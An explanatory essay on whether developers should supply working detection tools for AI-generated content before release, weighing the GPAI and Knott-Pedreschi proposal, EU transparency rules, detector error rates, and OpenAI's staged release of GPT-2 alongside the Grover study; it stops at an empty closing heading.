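# Should AI developers build detection tools before releasing generative models?

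## What detection tools are and what "before release" can mean

A generative model is an AI model that produces text, images, audio or video. People often cannot tell its output from human work, especially when they come across it outside the app that made it. A detector is a tool that estimates whether an item came, wholly or partly, from AI or from a particular model. The proposal to require developers, the organisations that build these models, to supply a detector before release goes back to *State-of-the-art Foundation AI Models Should be Accompanied by Detection Mechanisms* (2023), a report by experts working with the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an international body whose members are governments. Three months later, Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2023) developed the idea into a principle for legislation in *Generative AI models should include detection mechanisms*. Much of the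 disagreement since then depends on what kind of detector people have in mind and what they mean by "before" and "release".

### Four ways to recognise AI output

A forensic detector uses only the content itself to identify AI output. It is usually a machine-learning model trained to pick up small regularities that distinguish AI output from human work. Anyone can build one without the help of the generative model's developer, even years after the model's release. Some, such as GPTZero, aim to recognise text from any model, while others look for the traces of a single one. The regularities fade as models improve, so Knott and colleagues expected detection from content alone to get worse quickly, as did Srinivasan (2024) in *Detecting AI fingerprints*, a guide to the competing methods. More than two years later, the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*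 (2026), drafted by independent experts, still treated forensic detection as too immature to meet the legal standard by itself and left it optional.

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in the content, which the developer typically creates by biasing the random choices a model makes as it generates. The developer has to add the pattern during generation or straight afterwards, before the user receives the file. Anyone checking for the watermark needs the key, the secret information that determines the pattern, or access to a service that holds it. How many people get that access is a separate decision. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes private watermarks, which only a small group such as a company's own staff can read, from restricted ones, which selected outsiders such as journalists can read under licence,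 and public ones, which anybody can check. A detector for one watermarking scheme generally cannot read another. In June 2026, the news industry's standards body noted that a fact-checker with a suspicious image must therefore upload it to each AI company's tool in turn (IPTC, 2026).

Signed metadata is a cryptographically signed note, attached to a file, that records how the file was made. The main standard is C2PA, named after the coalition of technology and media companies that wrote it; users see it as "Content Credentials". The developer's system has to write and sign the note when it produces or exports the file. Checking requires no secret, since any software that follows the standard can read the note and verify that nobody has altered the note or the file since the signing. However, the checker needs an intact file, because taking a screenshot, re-recording, or copying text out of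 a document loses the note. Plain text has no place for a note, although PDF and Word files do. Young and colleagues caution that the signature identifies who vouches for the file's history, but the checker still has to decide whether to trust that signer.

An output log is a developer's private record of everything its model has produced. Checking an item means searching the log for a match, allowing for some rewording, much as a plagiarism checker searches earlier essays. For pictures and sound, the developer can instead store fingerprints, which are short codes computed from the content that stay roughly the same after minor edits. Logging has to begin with the first output, and whoever checks an item needs the log or, more realistically, an answer from the company that holds it. Knott and colleagues thought the method deserved more attention, partly because it seemed to withstand paraphrasing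 better than watermarks did. Srinivasan thought it impractical, chiefly because the company must indefinitely keep whatever its users generate, which privacy law in some places may forbid.

Watermarks, signed metadata and output logs therefore all require the developer's cooperation at the moment of generation. Suppose a company launches an image model in January and switches on its watermark in June. It can mark everything from June onwards, but not the copies of January's pictures already in circulation. Only a forensic detector can be added later and still cover the earlier output. In 2024 Srinivasan warned that while governments were still settling on best practice, unmarked content might spread too widely for anyone to trace it afterwards. Knott and colleagues concluded that if reliable detection depends on how the generator is set up, only the organisation that builds the generator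 can provide it.

### Two kinds of error

Detectors make two kinds of error. If a teacher uses one to check essays, a false positive is an essay that a pupil wrote unaided but the tool flags, and a false negative is an essay that a chatbot wrote but the tool passes. Many detectors give a score, and whoever sets the threshold for flagging can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other.

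The harm a given error rate does depends on how common AI-written work is. Suppose a chatbot wrote 50 of 1,000 essays, and a detector wrongly flags 1% of the honest essays and misses 10% of the chatbot's. It catches 45 chatbot essays but also flags nine or ten honest ones, so about one accused pupil in six has done nothing wrong. If the chatbot wrote only ten of the essays, the detector catches nine and wrongly accuses about ten pupils. Srinivasan had cases like this in mind when he wrote that even a 1% false positive rate is unlikely to be good enough for many uses, including education. He also warned against reading much into a single figure for "accuracy". In the first example, a tool that flagged nothing would be right 95% of the time.

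The four methods fail in different ways. A valid signature does not appear by chance on a photograph that a person took, and a strong watermark match rarely does, so a false positive from either is more likely to be deliberate. Young and colleagues call this a "reversal" attack, in which a person forges or transplants a mark so that a genuine picture looks synthetic, or tampers with the evidence so that a synthetic one looks genuine. False negatives are more ordinary. They occur when someone has stripped the mark or the item came from another company's model. So when one developer's detector finds nothing, the teacher still can't conclude that the pupil wrote the essay, because the tool only looks for traces of that developer's model, and those may have been removed.

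### Three senses of "before"

A company that says it had a detector before release may mean only that its own staff could recognise the model's output. That doesn't help a teacher trying to identify the output on launch day. But if the company has marked all the output since the first day, or kept a complete log of it, it can open the detector to others a year later and the detector will work on the old output too.

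A stronger claim is that the public can use the detector on the day the model comes out. Knott and colleagues ask that the tool be freely available once the model is public. The European Commission's Code of Practice is one halfway position. Under it, companies should offer the public a free detector wherever people may encounter the content, but they may limit the detector for watermarks in plain text to verified experts, because its results may mislead. A detector that is open to the public may still be inaccurate. Srinivasan recounts that OpenAI offered everyone a forensic detector for text, then withdrew it because it was not accurate enough.

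The most demanding sense of "before release" is that the developer has already shown someone outside the company that the detector is reliable. Knott and colleagues propose that developers "demonstrate" this. They say the test should use AI-made and human-made items that were not in the detector's training data, and the detector should withstand the evasion methods in use at the time. They would leave the acceptable error rates to those who interpret the law, since the right rates will change with the technology. They do not settle who should receive the demonstration, which seems a considerable gap, because a company blog post is hardly as strong a safeguard as a demonstration to a regulator with its own laboratory.

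In practice, a developer can meet one of these senses of "before release" without meeting the others. It could show a regulator in confidence that its detector works and never release the detector to the public. Companies that sign the Code of Practice must test their marking and detection before they put a system on the market, but they may use their own benchmarks until recognised ones exist, and they don't have to involve independent experts. Authorities can ask to see the documentation and try the tools, but a company could still follow the Code fully and launch before anyone outside had checked its figures.

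### What counts as release

"Release" is also an unclear term. In a research preview, a developer opens an unfinished system to outside users, often free of charge, and describes it as an experiment. People can copy output from a preview as easily as from a finished product, so the label makes little difference to detection. It also matters little under EU law, which has required companies to mark AI output and make it detectable since August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), these duties apply at the latest when a company places a system on the market or puts it into service, whether or not anybody pays. Scientists who build a talking system purely to study whether people can tell it from a human are exempt. Testing before a system reaches the market is also exempt, unless it takes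 place in real-world conditions. Under that wording, a preview open to anyone looks very much like a release.

Detection is easiest when the model is offered as a paid service. The developer runs the model on computers it controls, so it can mark or log every output and later replace a weak watermark with a better one. Other firms build many products on the same model, and Knott and colleagues observed that a detector for the underlying model also works on what those products generate. They would therefore put the duty to provide a detector on the fairly small number of organisations that build the underlying models.

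When a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own computer and alter it. The developer can't see what these copies produce, so it cannot keep a log. It may release the model with a watermark switched on, but Srinivasan points out that switching it off can be as simple as deleting a few lines of code. The developer also cannot recall the copies if its detector turns out to be poor, so any useful check has to happen before the first download. The proposal by Knott and colleagues would bind the developers of open models too, though they left open whether posting a model on a code-sharing site such as GitHub or Hugging Face counts as public use. The European Commission applies the law's duties to open-source systems, meaning working applications, but not to a model on its own. It only encourages the developer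 of such a model to build in marking.

A company can also keep its model to itself and publish only what the model makes. Knott and colleagues would apply their rule in that case, but not to a model built for a client if only the client's staff will see the output, because they care whether the content reaches people who may need to know where it came from. They did not decide whether the rule should apply to models already in use when it takes effect.

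Some people hold that developers should not release any generative model to the public until they have demonstrated a reliable way to recognise its output. Advocates of staged release want developers to publish smaller or weaker versions first and study their effects before publishing stronger ones. Others oppose making release depend on detection because they think detection tools are too easy to evade or cover too few models.

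## The case for requiring a working detector before release

Alistair Knott of Victoria University of Wellington and Dino Pedreschi of the University of Pisa led the group that proposed the rule. Their co-authors include Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, prominent AI researchers who testified at a US Senate hearing on AI oversight in 2023. The group's first version, which GPAI published that July, covered only models that advanced the state of the art. The group justified it partly by a general right to know whether a person or a machine produced what one reads. By October, Knott and colleagues had extended the rule to any "foundation model", a large general-purpose generative model, that its developer intends for public use. They had also added a more modest justification, based on food labels. They argue that shoppers have no universal right to know what is in their food, but that for particular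 products the need for this information is great enough to make the producer pay for providing it.

The comparison isn't exact, because a food label comes with the food and states a fact, whereas someone using a detector has to suspect an item, upload it and interpret a probability. But the comparison does make clear that the group has to show both that people in particular situations need to know where content came from and that the developer should bear the cost.

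### The argument step by step

1. People need to assess content differently depending on whether a person or an AI system produced it.
2. They cannot rely on those who spread AI output to say where it came from.
3. As generative models improve, it becomes harder to recognise their output from the content alone.
4. Reliable detection therefore requires changes to the generator, such as a watermark or an output log.
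5. Only the organisation that builds the generator can make those changes, so the law should make that organisation responsible for a working detector.

### Why readers need to know

Knott and colleagues give four examples of people who would judge a text differently if they knew that an AI had written it, though they do not claim that human work is better. A teacher wants to know how much a pupil has learned. An employer wants to know how much work a contractor put into a report and how carefully they supervised it. A moderator at a social media company wants to know whether a post belongs to a large campaign, since AI can produce personalised messages in bulk. A patient who receives written advice from a doctor wants to know how thoroughly anyone has checked it for errors.

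The teacher's case seems the strongest, because the essay is meant to show what the pupil can do. A detector doesn't give the employer or the patient quite the information they want. One doctor may draft advice with a chatbot and check every line, while another sends the draft unread, and a detector would give the same result for both. Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *AI content detection in the emerging information ecosystem*, suggest treating a positive result as a reason to ask further questions. The teacher could talk to the pupil about the essay, for example. That works when the reader can question the author, but a stranger reading a post usually can't.

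In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested whether people are less persuaded by an argument when they are told an AI wrote it. They showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for one of four little-discussed policies. They told some that an expert AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no author. The arguments raised support by almost ten points on a 100-point scale. About 95% of the AI-label group believed the label, but the group's support rose by nearly the same amount as in the group with no label, and the results make a difference of more than two points either way unlikely. The label also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. However, the messages relied on evidence and expert opinion, and the researchers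 think an AI label might do more to weaken messages written in a more personal style.

Other experiments did find an effect, but not always a helpful one. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people rated advice as less reliable and less empathic when it was labelled as written by an AI, by a little over a quarter of a standard deviation. They rated advice labelled "human + AI" just as low, although the patient in the example would be hoping for a human's involvement. A press release, *AI disclosure labels may do more harm than good* (2026), describes research in which AI labels made true scientific posts less credible and false ones more credible.

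Some people plausibly need to know where a text came from, but the evidence doesn't support the idea that knowing will protect them from being misled. This matters least for moderators, because a platform that discovers a coordinated campaign can remove it whether or not a label would have changed any reader's mind.

### Why voluntary disclosure falls short

When Knott and colleagues wrote, California already required certain bots to identify themselves, and the EU's draft AI Act would have required people who spread deepfakes to label them. The group supported such disclosure rules but pointed out that a chatbot's notice is lost when someone copies its answer elsewhere, and that a person who wants to deceive will ignore a duty to label.

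Honest people also have reasons not to disclose that they used AI. *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* describes an experiment in which 1,276 adults judged a doctor less competent, trustworthy and empathic, and were less willing to make an appointment, if they read that the doctor used AI, even for administration. In 16 experiments with 27,491 people for *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, Raj, Berg and Seamans found that readers thought less of creative writing when they believed an AI had written it or helped to write it. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 more experiments in which disclosure reduced trust, even among people who already suspected that the author had used AI.

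Some people don't think there is anything to disclose. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) cites a survey of 777 researchers, which suggests that some keep quiet because they have judged their own use appropriate or because using AI has become normal. It also describes a study in which readers of research abstracts trusted the text more when they saw a disclosure and speculated about the author when they didn't. The penalty for disclosing may therefore depend on the setting, and Michigan Ross, the business school where Berg works, calls it an open question whether the penalty will last. If it fades, honest users will have less reason to hide their AI use. Fraudsters and propagandists will still not disclose, so the second step of the argument holds for the people who worry the group most.

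### Why the duty falls on the developer

The group's third step rests on how generative models are trained. They learn to reproduce the patterns in human work, and the better they do so, the fewer differences a forensic detector can use. In 2024, Knott and colleagues conceded that outsiders sometimes build good detectors without the developer's help. They called methods for recognising images from Stable Diffusion, an image generator, "impressively reliable", and saw some promise in new methods for text. But they noted that once someone identifies a difference between AI and human work, a developer can train the next model to remove it. The third step is therefore best read as a claim about how long a forensic detector stays useful. A forensic detector that worked well on launch day could still satisfy the proposed rule, which doesn't specify a detection method.

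Developers probably need to change the generator, since every other method that the European Commission's *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (2026) lists for text depends on their cooperation.

However, those changes may be necessary but not enough. *Generative AI Transparency*, a report by the EU's Joint Research Centre, concluded that metadata, watermarking, fingerprinting and detection all fell short for text, audio, images and video. It had looked for methods that were efficient, preserved the data, survived alteration and resisted manipulation. If no method is good enough, a strict rule against releasing a model without a reliable detector would ban releasing models at all. EU law avoids this by requiring reliability only as far as it is technically feasible, but the 2023 proposal has no such exception. The group behind the proposal thinks the requirement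 is achievable. A later essay by members of the group, *If reliable AI content detection tools become available, should we use them?*, cites a Google text watermark with detection rates of up to 95%.

The fact that only the developer can do this isn't enough to show that the law should require it, since the developer usually isn't the one deceiving anybody. Knott and colleagues add that the leading companies are already expert in searching large collections of text, which is what checking an output log involves. The companies also need detectors themselves to filter AI output from their training data, because training a model on it indiscriminately makes the model worse, a problem known as "model collapse".

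Another reason, which the group added later, is that only the developer holds the prompts. If a woman writes a letter and asks a chatbot to tidy it up, the developer can see that most of the work was hers and leave out the watermark, whereas an outside detector has only the finished letter to analyze. This is an advantage, but it also lets the developer decide what counts as AI-made. A developer whose customers dislike detection would have a reason to count less text as AI-made.

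A company that provides a detector on its own may lose business to one that doesn't. In 2024 Knott and colleagues cited a press report of an OpenAI survey in which nearly 30% of the ChatGPT users surveyed said they would use the product less if it supported reliable detection and a rival didn't. A law that binds every company removes that disadvantage. GPAI had already argued in 2023 that a legal duty was probably necessary because some firms would not provide a detector voluntarily.

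### Why the detector has to come first

Developers cannot mark or log earlier output, so every month of delay adds material that only forensic detectors might recognise. This material may also become more misleading once marking begins. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes earlier research on an "implied truth effect", in which warnings on some items make the items without warnings more believable, even after researchers explain the labelling policy. If people come to expect marks on AI pictures, an unmarked one made before marking began may start to look more genuine.

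This only shows that marking or logging should start with the first output, not that the detector must be ready by then. The reason to demonstrate the detector before launch is that it might not work. If a watermark is too faint to survive ordinary editing, the company can strengthen it in future output but not in output it has already produced. A company that keeps logs can improve its search method later and apply it to old entries, so testing before release is most valuable when a company relies on watermarks.

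A regulator also has most leverage before launch, when the company has to produce evidence to get permission and nobody depends on the product yet. After launch, the regulator has to prove a breach, and if it orders a withdrawal, schools, businesses and paying customers lose a tool they use. The EU's treatment of existing systems fits this pattern. According to Conventus Law's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, generative systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply with the marking and detection duties, while new ones had to comply at once. Giving established products time to adapt is ordinary practice, but it let these systems produce unmarked output for up to four more months.

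New technologies often improve rapidly and then level off, and GPAI argues for acting early partly because nobody knew in 2023 how close generative models were to that point. If they were still at an early stage, both the risks and the difficulty of recognising their output would grow. The report contrasts its approach with proposals for auditing language models that put more weight on checks after release. The two approaches are compatible, since some effects only become visible once people use a model.

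### How the rule would work

The proposed law would require a reliable detector but let developers choose the method. Knott and colleagues wanted the legislation to avoid naming any technique so that it would not become outdated when a better one appeared. They contrasted this with the promise several large companies made to the White House in 2023. That promise covered watermarks for audio and images but not text, and it committed the companies to using a particular technique rather than to making detection reliable.

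Under GPAI's proposal, the detector would give the probability that the model had written a short text, with a margin of uncertainty, and might decline to answer for a very short one. In a longer text, it could pick out the passages that were probably AI-written. It should treat a document with a few scattered AI suggestions as human work, but not one with dense suggestions. GPAI would allow limits on how often people could use the free tool, since a person trying to evade detection could otherwise keep submitting altered versions until one passed.

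The group proposed an aggregator, a tool that sends an item to many detectors and combines their results, so that people wouldn't have to try each developer's detector themselves. It would have to focus on the most popular models, but the group expected a few models to dominate the market. They suggested that a business, a non-profit, an international regulator or the developers themselves could run it.

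A tool that combines several detectors can wrongly flag more human writing than any one of them does. Suppose ten detectors each wrongly flag 1% of human essays, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the combined tool reports a match whenever any detector does, it will wrongly flag nearly 10% of human essays. Each developer could pass its own test while the tool teachers use performs much worse, so the acceptable error rate for one detector depends on how many others will run alongside it.

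Knott and colleagues expected a continuing contest between detection and evasion, so they asked for a detector that is reliable "in the current adversarial context". That covers evasion methods already in use, such as software that rewords a text, but not every future one. This is a reasonable standard at release, but a detector that meets it then may fail months later. In 2024 the group read the EU's AI Act as requiring developers to keep looking for new detection methods whenever evaders get ahead. A single test before release would not meet that requirement by itself.

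The rule exempts "downstream" products, those that other firms build on an existing model, because the original model's detector should still recognise their output. That holds for a simple chatbot built on one model, but a writing app might pass the text through a second model that rewords it and damages the watermark. Conventus Law warns that under EU law, by contrast, a company that builds its product on a third party's model can itself be required to mark output and make it detectable.

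### Cost and open questions

Knott and colleagues accepted that building and running a detector costs money, but thought developers could recover some of it through advertising, smaller firms could build on open-source tools, and governments could pay for research. They also wanted policymakers to consider the harm of having no detector, including the time teachers spend checking for AI-written work and the damage disinformation does to democracies. They gave no figures, so their replies suggest the cost is manageable but don't show that the benefits exceed it. GPAI added that the rule would lead companies to compete over who could build the best detector, and that an international agreement would be the best way to keep any country's firms from falling behind.

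The group was less certain about which models the rule should cover. They preferred to judge a model by how realistic its output is, because size and complexity are poor guides when developers can train a small model to imitate a large one. They admitted that enforcement would be harder for open models. GPAI had also asked whether university and government laboratories should have to comply, or only the largest companies.

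Two of the open questions matter a good deal in practice. The first is whether the rule should cover models already in use. Exempting them would leave out the products people know best, while including them would require a deadline, as in the EU, because a condition of release can't apply to a model that is already out. The second is whether publishing a model in a public code repository counts as release. If it doesn't, a developer could avoid the rule by publishing the model there and leaving others to build the product.

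They also set no maximum error rates. In 2024 they said that the main aim should be to minimise false positives, since a wrong accusation can damage a person's reputation and may lead a platform to restrict that person's writing. They asked for checks that these errors do not affect some demographic groups more than others, and expected technical standards to settle the details in the EU. Pedreschi later contributed to that work as vice-chair of the working group on developers' duties for the Code of Practice, according to the University of Pisa's *EU AI Office Names Dino Pedreschi Vice-Chair of Working Group 1*.

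### Duties for platforms and search engines

The 2023 proposal would give a detector to anyone who wants to check something, but most people won't check most of what they read. In the 2024 follow-up, Knott and colleagues therefore considered who should have to use reliable detectors once they exist. They expected schools, universities and many businesses to adopt detectors voluntarily, because their reputations depend on knowing who did the work. Newspapers and broadcasters have a similar interest, but the group thought they also had a moral duty to check everything they publish and flag whatever is AI-made. It asked governments to consider making that duty a legal requirement.

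The group thought social media companies would have to be compelled to act on AI content, because they make money by attracting users and US law generally does not hold them responsible for what users post. It would require them to scan every post and flag those made by AI. It also wanted platforms to remove networks of accounts that use AI content in a single hidden campaign, and to show people fewer posts from accounts that publish large amounts of it for advertising revenue. Platforms would let users opt out of all AI content, and would report how much of it they carried and how the amount changed around elections.

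The group proposed that search engines exclude websites that publish large amounts of AI content without saying so, and rank borderline cases lower. It believed search companies already had a commercial incentive to do much of this, but wanted regulators to monitor whether that incentive was enough, given Google's dominance. Google's stated policy at the time was to rank pages by quality, whatever their origin.

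These duties would make detectors far more useful and their mistakes far more consequential. If a platform scans a million human-written posts a day with a tool that wrongly flags 1% of them, it mislabels 10,000 posts daily. The authors argued that restricting AI content raises fewer free-speech problems than restricting human writing, since a person who posts a text that an AI wrote from scratch has spread it without expressing it. But that argument does not apply to the 10,000 mislabeled posts, which people wrote themselves. It is also weak when someone uses AI to word their own opinion better, and the authors accept that a person's claim to free expression is stronger the more they contribute to the work.

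They also said that during periods when detection fails, platforms should prominently tell users that their usual checks aren't working, so that nobody takes the absence of a flag as evidence that a person wrote something.

Governments differ in how much they involve platforms. The EU's Code of Practice encourages developers to work with others to make their detectors available inside the platforms where people encounter content, according to Verfassungsblog (2026), a forum for legal scholars. China goes further and places marking and labelling duties on platforms and their users.

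## The case for releasing in stages: GPT-2 and later practice

Four years before Knott and colleagues proposed their rule, OpenAI released GPT-2, a model that might fill the internet with convincing fake text, in stages. It published small versions first and used the time between releases to study how people used them and how well anyone could detect the output. OpenAI documented its decisions in unusual detail. The project also produced a detector, which OpenAI released with the largest version while warning that the detector was not accurate enough to rely on alone.

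### What OpenAI withheld

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, and OpenAI had trained it on eight million web pages to predict the next word. Given an opening sentence, it could continue in the same style for a page or more, though a good sample usually took a few tries and the model sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) said that the lab would not release the trained model, its dataset or the training code, because it feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others, or automate spam and abusive posts. OpenAI did publish a technical paper and a model about one-twelfth the size.

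OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted it wasn't sure the decision was right. It knew that other groups could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give AI researchers time to discuss the consequences. At that point it promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months. It adopted the term "staged release" in May, when it published the second model.

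| Release in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample output from all four sizes, and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | A report on the first six months, and a template agreement for sharing models with researchers |
| November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector and an updated report |

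### The reasoning behind the stages

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) gives the fullest account of the reasoning for staged release. Larger models tend to write more coherent text, which makes them more useful and easier to misuse. A developer that releases the small version first can look for misuse while the model is still fairly weak, and use what it learns to decide about the next size. The delay also gives other researchers time to work on defences and the public time to become more sceptical of what it reads.

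In May, OpenAI said that before releasing the second model it had considered how easily people could get coherent text from each size, how much human help the model needed, how soon others were likely to publish something similar, and how much demand there was for beneficial uses. OpenAI didn't say how much evidence of harm would stop the next release. In August, it added that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million model could change its plans, but again didn't say what would be enough, so nobody outside the company could tell whether the model had passed or failed. A rule requiring a working detector would at least make it clear when a developer had failed, once someone had set the error rates.

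OpenAI also couldn't recall a model after releasing it. If the 355-million-parameter model had turned out to be harmful, the company could have withheld the next one, but people would still have had the copies they downloaded.

### What the partners studied

OpenAI gave four research groups access to the larger models before releasing them to the public, either through a secure interface or under a legal agreement that barred commercial use. Cornell University studied how readers respond to machine-written disinformation, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon looked for biases in the output. The University of Texas at Austin studied whether detectors still work after someone has trained the model further on a particular kind of text.

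In early tests by Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain of Politiwatch, a person picked out the most readable of GPT-2's stories, much as a propagandist would. In one group, 72% of readers judged the chosen stories credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A larger test used no human selection. Each of the three larger GPT-2 models generated 300 stories from the first sentence of a *Times* article about a seized North Korean cargo ship, and a program removed advertisements and similar stray text. For each model, 200 people each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain combined the ratings into a credibility score out of ten.

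The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The difference between the top two was not statistically significant, though Kreps and McCain expected it would be with more readers. Many readers noticed contradictions or missing sources, and some said the story might be "fake news", but none said they thought a machine had written it. Some who spotted errors still rated the story credible because it seemed plausible.

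OpenAI treated the small gap between the two largest models as a reason to release the full one. This is a reasonable way to judge one more step, but it compares the new model only with the one OpenAI had released in August. A developer that always reasons this way can take small steps that add up to a large one. The full model scored 0.84 points higher than the 355-million-parameter model, and nobody had assessed that increase as a single step. The experiment also used only one news topic and measured how credible a single story seemed, whereas OpenAI had originally worried about how many stories one person could produce.

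The Middlebury team trained GPT-2 further on four collections of extremist writing, and the resulting models produced fairly consistent propaganda for each ideology. In a small test, an existing detector missed most of this text but almost never flagged human writing. The team argued that the detector could still be useful, because if it flagged even 1% or 2% of the posts from one network of accounts, an expert would have reason to suspect that the network was posting machine-generated text. That inference holds only if the detector flags far fewer than 1% of human posts, and the test was too small to establish that.

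OpenAI staff monitored public forums for signs of misuse. They found people discussing misuse, mostly with little technical understanding, and this discussion had declined by mid-May. They found no clear sign that anyone was writing the software a large spam or disinformation operation would need. Solaiman and colleagues cautioned that state-backed groups are hard to observe, and they knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. The monitoring is therefore decent evidence about amateurs but tells us little about the groups with the most money and skill. The team expected staged release to affect mainly people with low or moderate skills.

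### The detector that came with the model

OpenAI's first detector, from May, counted words and pairs of words. On a test where random guessing would be 50% accurate, it was 88% accurate for the smallest model's text but only 74% for the largest. When OpenAI limited the models to their 40 most likely words at each step, accuracy rose to between 93% and 97%. Any user of the model can change this setting, which made a difference of almost 20 points for the largest model. OpenAI also tried using the full GPT-2 model itself as a detector, flagging text based on the probability the model assigned to it. This was 83% to 85% accurate on text written under the same restriction, but accuracy fell to 76% when OpenAI trained the generator further on Amazon reviews and kept the original model as the detector.

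For the final release, OpenAI built a better detector from RoBERTa, an existing language model designed to analyse text rather than write it. The detector recognised the full model's text with about 95% accuracy. It did better on longer passages, passing 90% at roughly 70 English words. OpenAI said this was not accurate enough for the detector to be used alone, and wanted people to combine it with human judgement, public education and information about the accounts behind a text, such as how many share an internet address.

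In August, OpenAI had estimated that a detector in real use would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate on many kinds of output. By that standard, a tool with 95% accuracy makes 50 to 500 times too many errors. OpenAI also accepted that publishing the detector would help people evade it.

A strict rule requiring a reliable detector would have kept the full GPT-2 model from the public, because OpenAI considered the detector inadequate. OpenAI released the model anyway because it had seen no strong evidence of misuse and thought other defences could help. The clearest practical difference between the two approaches is probably that staged release allows a developer to decide that other evidence outweighs weak detection.

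The detector work also revealed a problem with releasing small models first. Detectors trained on the largest model's text worked well on text from smaller models, but detectors trained on a small model's text did worse on text from a larger one. People who had access only to the small versions of GPT-2 were therefore poorly placed to build a detector for the version OpenAI was holding back.

### Grover and the argument for releasing the generator

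In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI argued that defenders need the generator itself. They built a model called Grover to study machine-written fake news before it became common. Given a headline, Grover can write the article, invent an author and improve the headline. When it rewrote articles from propaganda websites, human raters gave its versions an average of 2.42 out of 3 for trustworthiness, compared with 2.19 for the originals.

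The team then turned Grover into a detector. They trained it and several rival detectors on 5,000 articles by Grover and 5,000 by people, and tested them on new articles. The Grover detector was 92% accurate, while the best of the others reached 73%. The team concluded that if developers keep strong generators private, defenders will have "little recourse" against people who build their own.

Their explanation is based on how models choose words. In a common method called nucleus sampling, the software chooses only from the most likely next words, up to some share of the total probability. Suppose the share is 96%. A person will sometimes use a word from the other 4%. If each word in a 100-word human passage has an independent 96% chance of falling inside the permitted set, the whole passage has about a 1.7% chance (0.96^100) of staying within it, while a generated passage always does. A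 detector based on Grover can estimate well which words Grover would have excluded, but a different model ranks words differently and so detects the pattern less reliably.

Removing the cut-off doesn't solve the forger's problem. Grover was trained on human text, so when it picks words freely, it sometimes makes odd choices and has to continue from them. The article then drifts further from normal writing as it gets longer. The team found that detection was hardest when the generator discarded only the least likely 2% to 6%.

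Grover's lead of 92% to 73% was partly due to its size. The winning detector had 1.5 billion parameters, while its largest rivals had around 350 million. Among detectors of similar size, Grover's lead fell from nineteen points to about nine. A 355-million-parameter version of Grover was 79.5% accurate at detecting the biggest generator's articles, compared with 70.1% for a GPT-2 detector of the same size and 68% for one based on BERT, a Google model of similar size.

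OpenAI's results also partly contradict the claim. Solaiman and colleagues found that a detector based on RoBERTa, which isn't a generator, recognised GPT-2's text better than a detector of equivalent capacity based on GPT-2. A good detector may therefore not need the generator's weights, but it does need many examples of the generator's output. In May, OpenAI had published about 250,000 samples for each model and setting, including models it had not released. These gave defenders much of what they needed without giving anyone the generator. They helped less against people who had retrained the model on their own material, because published samples can't cover every variation.

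One of the Grover experiments supports releasing small models first. The researchers gave a detector between 16 and 256 articles from the largest Grover model, which were too few to learn from, and its accuracy stayed around 50%. When they added articles from the middle-sized model, accuracy rose to around 78%. Releasing a smaller model can give defenders a partial head start, even if they need the larger model's output to reach high accuracy.

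The Grover team also released its model in stages. In The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*, Rowan Zellers explained that the team had published the code and the smaller models, but gave the largest only to research groups that applied. More than 30 groups received it. He thought the danger was limited because propagandists would still need a lot of human labour to keep the text on message, and because a serious adversary could afford to train a bigger model than Grover, which cost $35,000. He was unhappy with the vetting, which took a lot of time and relied on rules his team had invented itself. He wanted the research community to agree on rules that would discourage people from publishing attacks without defences.

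### Does publishing help defenders more than attackers?

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) traces the argument for publishing Grover largely to computer security. When a researcher finds a flaw in a program, telling people about it often makes them safer, because the company can write a fix within weeks and send it to everyone. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that this applies to the misuse of generative models, which often exploits ordinary social habits. In one case they described, criminals faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone. No software update can stop people from relying on voices to recognise each other.

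A detector could help in such a case, but somebody would have to run it on ordinary phone calls, which means surveillance, heavy computation and false alarms. An attacker can also use the detector to pick out fakes that it misses. The Grover team found that after they removed the articles their detector caught, the rest were harder to detect unless they also trained the detector on many articles of this kind. Shevlane and Dafoe added that the defenders are often large technology companies, which employ AI researchers and could make similar discoveries without outside help.

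They expected publication to help most those attackers who are skilled enough to use the research but not to do it themselves. They tentatively concluded that publishing would make misuse worse overall in a significant fraction of cases. Their conclusion isn't a complete case for secrecy, because they considered only security and not the wider benefits of open research. But it does weaken the idea that defenders automatically gain most when everyone has the generator.

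### The criticism of GPT-2's release

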